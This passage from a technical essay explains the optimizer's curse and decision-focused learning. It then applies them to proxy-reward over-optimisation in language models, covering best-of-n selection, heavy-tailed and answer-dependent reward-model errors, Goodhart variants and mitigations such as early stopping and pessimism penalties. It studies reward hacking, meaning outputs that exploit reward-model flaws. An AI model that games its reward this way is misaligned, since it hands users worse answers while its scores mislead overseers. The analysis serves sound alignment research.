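Two forum comments question whether charity evaluators need such a correction. One, on *The best cause will disappoint you*, argues for "cluster thinking", which combines several separate lines of argument, because successful forecasters in most fields work that way. The other, on *How we plan to approach uncertainty in our cost-effectiveness models*, argues that the curse does little harm if a few programmes are vastly better than the rest and the errors are small, because a poor programme would then need an improbably large error to reach the top. The same reasoning applies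 in the example where one option in ten is worth 20, but it fails if the errors are heavy-tailed too.

### Buying information where it could change the choice

Shrinkage can't recover the regret that comes from missing information. The value of new information depends on how close the decision is. Let d be the gap between the posterior means of two options, and s the standard deviation of the true gap around it. If everything is normal, learning both true values before choosing is worth

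s·φ(d/s) − d·Φ(−d/s)

on average. For options A and B, d is 3.76 and s is 3.03, so the information is worth 0.16. If the posterior means had been equal, it would have been worth 1.21, nearly eight times as much.

Most of the 0.16 comes from B. Learning B's true value alone is worth 0.13, because B could still turn out to be excellent. Learning A's alone is worth almost nothing, since A is very unlikely to fall below 5.7. High uncertainty alone does not make an option worth studying. If B were just as uncertain but had a far lower posterior mean, no plausible finding about it would change the choice. Similarly, Liu (2026) argues in *Decision-Focused Learning* that collecting data wherever a predictive model is most uncertain is a poor strategy when the aim is a good decision.

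Better estimates can greatly improve the choice when there are many options. With titotal's 30 speculative charities, cutting the standard deviation of the errors from 200 to 50 would double the actual effect of the chosen charity, from 91 to 183 lives per million dollars. A funder with 100 million dollars could spend up to half of it on such research and still save as many lives. A funder with 1 million could spend only half a million, which might not pay for the same research.

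### Training predictors on the decisions they lead to

A model that predicts costs usually learns by minimising its prediction errors. Elmachtoub and Grigas's "smart predict-then-optimise" instead trains it to minimise the regret of the resulting decisions. The two goals can conflict because a smaller error can lead to a worse decision. If a project would save 10 and the model predicts a saving of 1, the project is still rightly approved despite an error of 9. If it would save only 1 and the model predicts a loss of 1, an error of 2 is enough to get it wrongly rejected.

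Regret is awkward to train on because it stays constant until the decision changes, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives the training algorithm no direction. For purely linear costs, Elmachtoub and Grigas replace it with a convex upper bound:

surrogate loss = (2ĉ − c)·π(c) − v(2ĉ − c).

The vector 2ĉ − c is the reflection of the true costs c through the prediction ĉ. The loss is the regret that the truly best decision would have if the costs were 2ĉ − c. For a project that would save 1, the loss is zero only if the model predicts a saving of at least 0.5, so a prediction that favours the right decision by a smaller margin still incurs a loss.

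The loss is an upper bound on the regret because v(2ĉ − c) is at most (2ĉ − c)·π(ĉ). The loss is therefore at least (2ĉ − c)·(π(c) − π(ĉ)), which equals the regret plus 2ĉ·(π(c) − π(ĉ)). The last term is never negative, since π(ĉ) is the cheapest decision under ĉ.

Liu's tutorial concludes that better predictions do not in general lead to better decisions. Training a model on decisions can help when the model has the wrong form and has to make errors somewhere. In Aldridge's route-planning experiments, bad prediction caused almost none of the least-squares model's regret when costs were linear in the features, but almost two thirds of it at the highest power tested. Training a linear model better might remove only part of that regret. If a model can learn the conditional mean of every cost, training it on decisions adds nothing, because acting on that mean is already the best use of the information.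 The proof by Hu, Kallus and Mao supports ordinary prediction when the model has the right form.

Two papers combine decision training with protection against other errors. *Smart Predict–then–Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets* (2026) applies decision training to investment and favours robust versions, which hedge against bad outcomes. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) develops a version with guarantees that hold when the features used for prediction are slightly wrong.

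The method takes more computation, because the training algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem repeatedly for each case. It can also make forecasts worse. If costs are purely linear, doubling every predicted cost leaves the decision unchanged, so training on regret alone does not correct errors in the overall level of the predictions. A town could choose the right bridge using cost forecasts that are useless for setting its budget.

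### Penalising uncertain options

A simpler response is to subtract a penalty from each estimate in proportion to the standard deviation of its error. If all the errors have the same standard deviation, the penalty lowers every forecast equally and doesn't change the ranking. To make the winner's forecast right on average, the penalty has to equal the expected disappointment. For titotal's 30 speculative charities, that is 1.8 standard deviations, or 365 lives. An evaluator who subtracted that much would underestimate about 97% of the charities.

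When some estimates are more reliable than others, a penalty for uncertainty can improve the choice. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 9 for option A and 4 for option B, the same order as their posterior means. But adding a penalty on top of shrinkage can lower the average value of the choice. Suppose a third option has a posterior mean of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 2.9. It is worth 1 more than A on average, but its 20th percentile is 8.1 and A's is 8.7, so ranking by the 20th percentile would put A first. Someone who dislikes risk might accept that loss.

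Robust optimisation is even more cautious. The chooser considers every set of values that the data allow and picks the decision with the best worst case. *The Value of Human Expertise* (Sturt, 2026) shows how this can be too cautious. A company wants to improve the range of products in one of its shops, but has sales data for only a few past ranges. Many models of customer behaviour fit those data, and for almost any new range, some of them predict poor sales. The company may therefore find no new range that it can trust to beat the old one.

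Sturt's solution is to use what the shop's manager probably knew. If the manager chose the past ranges with some knowledge of the customers, the best of them was probably not far from optimal, so the company can give less weight to models under which it was much worse. The company doesn't have to specify exactly how far the best past range was from optimal. Sturt calculates each candidate range's guaranteed revenue for every possible gap, and the company judges which gaps are plausible. In a small numerical example, he finds new ranges that are certain to beat the best past range if that range was close to optimal, and that do not fall far below it in the worst case.

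## What does this say about optimising a proxy reward?

A language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, can produce more answers to a question than people can grade. Developers therefore ask people to pick the better answer in a limited number of pairs, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements. The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a number used in place of the quality that people want.

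The simplest way to use such a score is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to write high-scoring answers more often.

The proxy score is the estimate, the answer's real quality is the true value, and the disappointment is the amount by which the chosen answer's quality falls short of its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, connect the problem with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The optimizer's curse alone does not imply that too much optimisation makes the results worse, though machine-learning researchers often take Goodhart's law to mean this.

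### When the error is plain noise

Suppose the quality of a model's answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy score is quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. Quality then accounts for half of the scores' variance of 2, so on average half of the top-scoring answer's score is quality and half is error.

| Answers n | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true quality | Best quality among the n | Regret |
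|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

Disappointment grows with n, but so does true quality, and a noisier proxy only slows the gain. If the error had a variance of 9, the best of 100 answers would have an average quality of 0.79 instead of 1.77, and drawing more answers would still help. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart and give the general formula, which is the same as the one for Bayesian shrinkage. They point out that if this were the only problem, true reward would always rise with the proxy.

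If the error in a proxy reward is independent of an answer's true quality, best-of-n does at least as well, on average, as picking an answer at random, whatever the error's distribution. This is because, for any given error, a better answer gets a higher score and so has at least as good a chance of being selected.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied a case close to this model, using systems that improve their own written instructions. In each round, a language model proposes four rewrites, tests them on a small set of questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. The test score is an unbiased estimate of accuracy as long as the questions are fresh. For changes accepted in the first round, the measured gain on 16 questions overstated the real gain by 9.1 percentage points on average, and a normal model of the optimizer's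 curse predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, the overstatement was 3.2 points and the prediction was 3.8. In individual settings, the predictions were often several points off.

The loops reused the same questions in every round. By the end, the score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions when the loops reused 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when they reused 256.

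A loop like this can make results worse even when the measurement error is purely random, because the current version may be better than every proposal. Suppose every rewrite lowers accuracy by 2 points and each measured change has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. At least one of four rewrites will look like an improvement 82% of the time, so the loop loses 1.6 points per round on average, even though every change it accepts looks like a gain. Hu and Tang prove that this happens when all proposals are equally harmful and the questions are new each time. Their exploratory runs showed some degradation, but their preregistered experiments did not.

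### Errors with heavy tails

Best-of-n does not replace a current version, so quality can fall only if the error is of a different kind. One possibility is a heavy-tailed error, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a proxy that is the sum of quality and an independent error. If the error has a much heavier tail than quality, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error, so it reveals almost nothing about quality. They prove that the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold then approaches the average for all answers as the threshold rises. The proof assumes that the error's tail is slightly more regular than heavy-tailedness guarantees, and that quality's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of the threshold. If the error's tail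 is instead lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of answers above the threshold grows without bound as the threshold rises.

The problem can be worse in reinforcement learning. Developers usually limit how far training moves a model by penalising its KL divergence from the original model, which measures, in nats, how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. Suppose the original model gives an answer scoring above t with probability 1/t³, and training raises that probability to 1/t. The average score rises by about 1 or more, whatever t is. But the divergence falls from 0.37 nats at t = 10 to 0.08 at t = 100 and 0.013 at t = 1,000, because the model changes its behaviour in fewer cases as t grows. With normally distributed scores, raising the probability to 1/t would require a divergence of 5 nats at t = 10 and 50 at t = 100.

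When the errors are heavy-tailed, some models get an enormous proxy reward even though they are almost identical to the original model and no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such models exist, but training may not find them.

Best-of-n can't exploit this loophole, because n fixes its divergence from the original model at log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 nats for 100 answers. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the expected reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. This limits the scores, but quality can still fall back to average.

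*Whether or Where?* (2026) reports simulations of best-of-n with up to 512 answers and a true quality that stays within fixed limits. Quality never fell under normal errors, and it levelled off under Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential. The simulations also used Student's t errors, which have heavier tails than Laplace errors, especially with few degrees of freedom. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality rose and then fell at every correlation tested. With 30, it was still rising at 512 answers, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall. A test that finds no decline up to some n therefore does not rule out a decline at larger n.

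### Errors that depend on the answer

Heavy tails may not be the usual cause of falling quality. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts were mostly close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If the model had used the best sequence they found 1% of the time, it would have moved by 13 nats and its average reward would have risen by only about 0.02. They did not search every possible text, but they think a more likely explanation for falling quality is that the reward models' errors depend on quality.

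They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails. Quality is standard normal. The proxy is exact for answers with quality above 1 or below −1, and has a normal error with variance 4 for the mediocre answers in between. Answers that score 1.5 have an average quality of 0.89, but answers that score 4 average only 0.29, because answers with a quality of 4 are extremely rare and mediocre answers with a large positive error are much more common. Titotal's speculative charities ranked highest for the same reason.

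In this example, average quality tends to 1 as the score rises, not to zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest errors to reach a high score. The gain is still limited, whereas it would have been unlimited with an independent light-tailed error.

Questions with right and wrong answers give a simpler case. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers a reward model that gives right answers a higher average score, with both groups' scores normally distributed. If the wrong answers' scores are more spread out, selection helps at first and then hurts, because the highest scores of all belong to wrong answers. With means μ and standard deviations σ, the top wrong answer catches up with the top right one at roughly

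n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, n* is about 3,000. A small change in the reward model's errors can therefore move the turning point from a few answers to more than most users would draw.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls Goodhart's law benign when further optimisation keeps helping, weak when it becomes useless and strong when it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that the tails alone do not determine which of these applies. In one example, quality averages 1 and is never negative, and the largest errors fall mostly on answers whose quality is close to zero. The quality of the top-scoring answers therefore approaches zero. If the error had been independent of quality, with an equally heavy tail, their quality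 would only have returned to the average of 1.

Reward models can plausibly make this harmful kind of error, because selection favours answers unlike those in the training data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model may learn to score length itself and give high scores to answers far longer than anyone wants. They call this extremal Goodhart. The model's average error on ordinary answers can stay small, just as the dose-response line of Bastani and colleagues was accurate at almost every dose but not at the one it recommended.

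### Experiments with a model as the judge

To measure over-optimisation, Gao and colleagues needed to know the true quality of more answers than people could grade. They therefore treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

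The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. By this formula, if quality peaks at n = 20, it is back to its starting level at roughly n = 10,000.

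If the proxy's only fault were plain noise, the gold score would be roughly a straight line in d, so β measures the departure from the simple curse. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. β was smaller for larger proxies, and more training data generally improved the gold score. Penalising the KL divergence during reinforcement learning did not improve the trade-off between divergence and gold score, and had much the same effect as stopping early.

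The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement, so the experiment does not measure the gold model's own errors about what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, for methods that train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to measure how the height of the peak depends on the amount of data. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The peak gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For their smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight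 line explained only 57%. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm, doubling it would require raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power.

They derive this curve from a model of someone using noisy comparisons to choose among normally distributed options. In their proof the proxy is each option's expected quality given the comparisons, so it is calibrated and there is no disappointment. Quality in this model levels off once the information in the comparisons is used up, and never falls. The model therefore explains the height of the peak but not the decline after it.

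### Where should selection stop?

If quality rises and then falls, a developer can try to stop at the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes HedgeTune, a method for finding that peak. The developer first collects proxy and true scores for a sample of answers. HedgeTune then converts the proxy scores to percentiles, calculates how average true quality changes as selection gets stronger, and looks for the point where that rate of change is zero.

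Soft best-of-n is a gentler form of best-of-n that picks one of the n answers at random but favours high proxy scores. The probability of picking an answer is proportional to exp(λ × score), so λ = 0 ignores the proxy and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. The rate at which expected true quality changes with λ equals the covariance between true quality and proxy score within each set of n answers, averaged over sets, with each answer weighted by its probability of being picked. λ should therefore be increased from 0 while this average covariance is positive, and no further once it reaches zero.

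Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, as n grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. This is true if quality turns at most once as the proxy score rises, but they claim it for any bounded measure of quality, and that is too general. Their proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. Suppose the quality of an answer at quantile u of the proxy score is

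0.5 + u − 2u¹⁰ + 2u¹⁰⁰.

The average of uᵏ under best-of-n is n/(n + k), so the average quality is easy to calculate. It peaks at 0.87 for n = 2, falls to 0.43 near n = 30, and rises above 0.87 at about n = 175. A developer who stopped at the first peak would miss the higher quality at large n. Checking a wide range of n is therefore safer than assuming there is a single turning point.

In the main experiment, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Small proxies scored the answers, and some of these proxies were trained on data with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. When true quality rose and then fell as optimisation increased, tuning found a setting close to the peak. When optimising the proxy lowered true quality from the start, the best setting was to ignore the proxy. In a separate test, the proxy's ranking was reversed among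 only the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, tuned soft selection then achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) bounds the regret of both methods. The upper bound for best-of-n has one part that shrinks as n grows and another that does not. The second part is proportional to the proxy's largest error on any answer, since a large enough sample will eventually include that answer. The bound for soft best-of-n replaces the largest error with an average that gives extra weight to large errors, but it adds a term that shrinks only as selection becomes stricter. When the proxy is poor, some intermediate strictness can therefore give a better guarantee.

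These bounds are too loose to set n in practice. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so a bound on regret is informative only if it is below 1. If the language model gives a perfect answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the answer the proxy scores highest is equally rare, the part of the bound that does not shrink is 200 times the proxy's largest error. The bound is then below 1 only if the proxy is accurate to within 0.005 on every possible answer.

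Aminian and colleagues also tested a small language model on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse as n grew, and soft selection reduced the damage. The effect was small. Average harmlessness stayed between about 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Stopping early also gives up the good answers that a larger n would find. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar, on the grounds that the reward model is least reliable for those answers. This is a form of pessimism, which means acting on a cautious estimate of an uncertain value.

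To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network's error is small for answers like those it has seen and large for others, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward. Training the network requires prompts and the language model's own answers, but no human grades.

They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter language model and up to n = 512 answers per question. The questions came from GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks). They trained the unfamiliarity network only on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

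| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The reward model reduced accuracy on BigBench-Hard to a tenth of its peak at 512 answers. The penalty reduced the decline on all three sets of questions. But on the two harder sets, the penalty worked better alone than with the reward model, which suggests the reward model's scores had little value there.

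The penalty may help partly by demoting badly formatted answers. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The solution also ignored the required format for the final answer, which they think is probably why it looked unfamiliar. Preferring typical answers helps when those answers are well formatted and often right, but it would work less well where the best answers are unusual.

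The penalty depends on what the reward model has learned. Accuracy on GSM8K at 512 answers reached at most 74.9% when the reward model's internal representation was replaced with that of a randomly initialised network, compared with 81.0% for the original method in the same test.

### How far does the analogy go?

Several of these papers connect the curse to reward optimisation. Khalaf and colleagues describe best-of-n as subject to the winner's curse. Hu and Tang name the optimizer's curse and call reward over-optimisation the corresponding phenomenon, while Aouad and colleagues compare reward optimisation to noisy selection among normal variables. The rest of this section applies the covariance formulas to a reward model, which is an inference from the mathematics.

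The formula for disappointment carries over exactly. For each possible answer, let w be its probability after optimisation divided by its probability under the original model. If the proxy's error averages zero over the original model's answers, then

expected disappointment = Cov(error, w),

where the covariance is also taken over the original model's answers. The average error after optimisation is the original average of error times w, and w itself averages 1, so the product's average is the covariance. This holds for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning, with any shape of error, provided the original model could have produced every answer that the optimised one gives. With a heavy-tailed error, the covariance can be enormous even though w is close to 1 for almost every answer.

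By the same argument, the gain in true quality is Cov(quality, w). In the normal example with 100 answers, both covariances are 1.77. Over-optimisation begins when Cov(quality, w) starts to fall. Disappointment alone does not show when this happens, because disappointment grows both before and after.

Disappointment also means less in practice for a reward model than for a bridge. Comparisons between answers determine only the differences between scores, so their overall level is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues had to shift and rescale their proxies before comparing them with the gold model. A raw score of 3.55 doesn't by itself show how good an answer is. A user who sees only the selected answer cares about its quality and the regret.

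The formulas for the value of perfect information assume that the chooser knows the distribution of the uncertain values and acts on their mean, so an average error of zero is not enough. The normal example meets this assumption once the user has the scores, because each answer's expected quality is half its score, so the highest-scoring answer is the best choice. The regret of 0.73 at n = 100 is then the value of perfect information, which is the most that a perfect judge of those 100 answers could add.

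A learned reward model gives no such guarantee for answers unlike its training data. The answer with the highest score may not have the highest expected quality, so some of the regret comes from using the available information badly. On GSM8K at 512 answers, the pessimistic penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% without any new human grades. Nearly ten percentage points of the regret were therefore avoidable, and a calculation that treated the reward model's scores as expected qualities would not have included them.

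A developer can estimate both covariances from a sample of answers with true scores, but only for the strengths of selection that the sample covers. If one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model, a sample of 1,000 answers will usually contain none, while the 60,000 answers drawn for best-of-60,000 will almost certainly include at least one.
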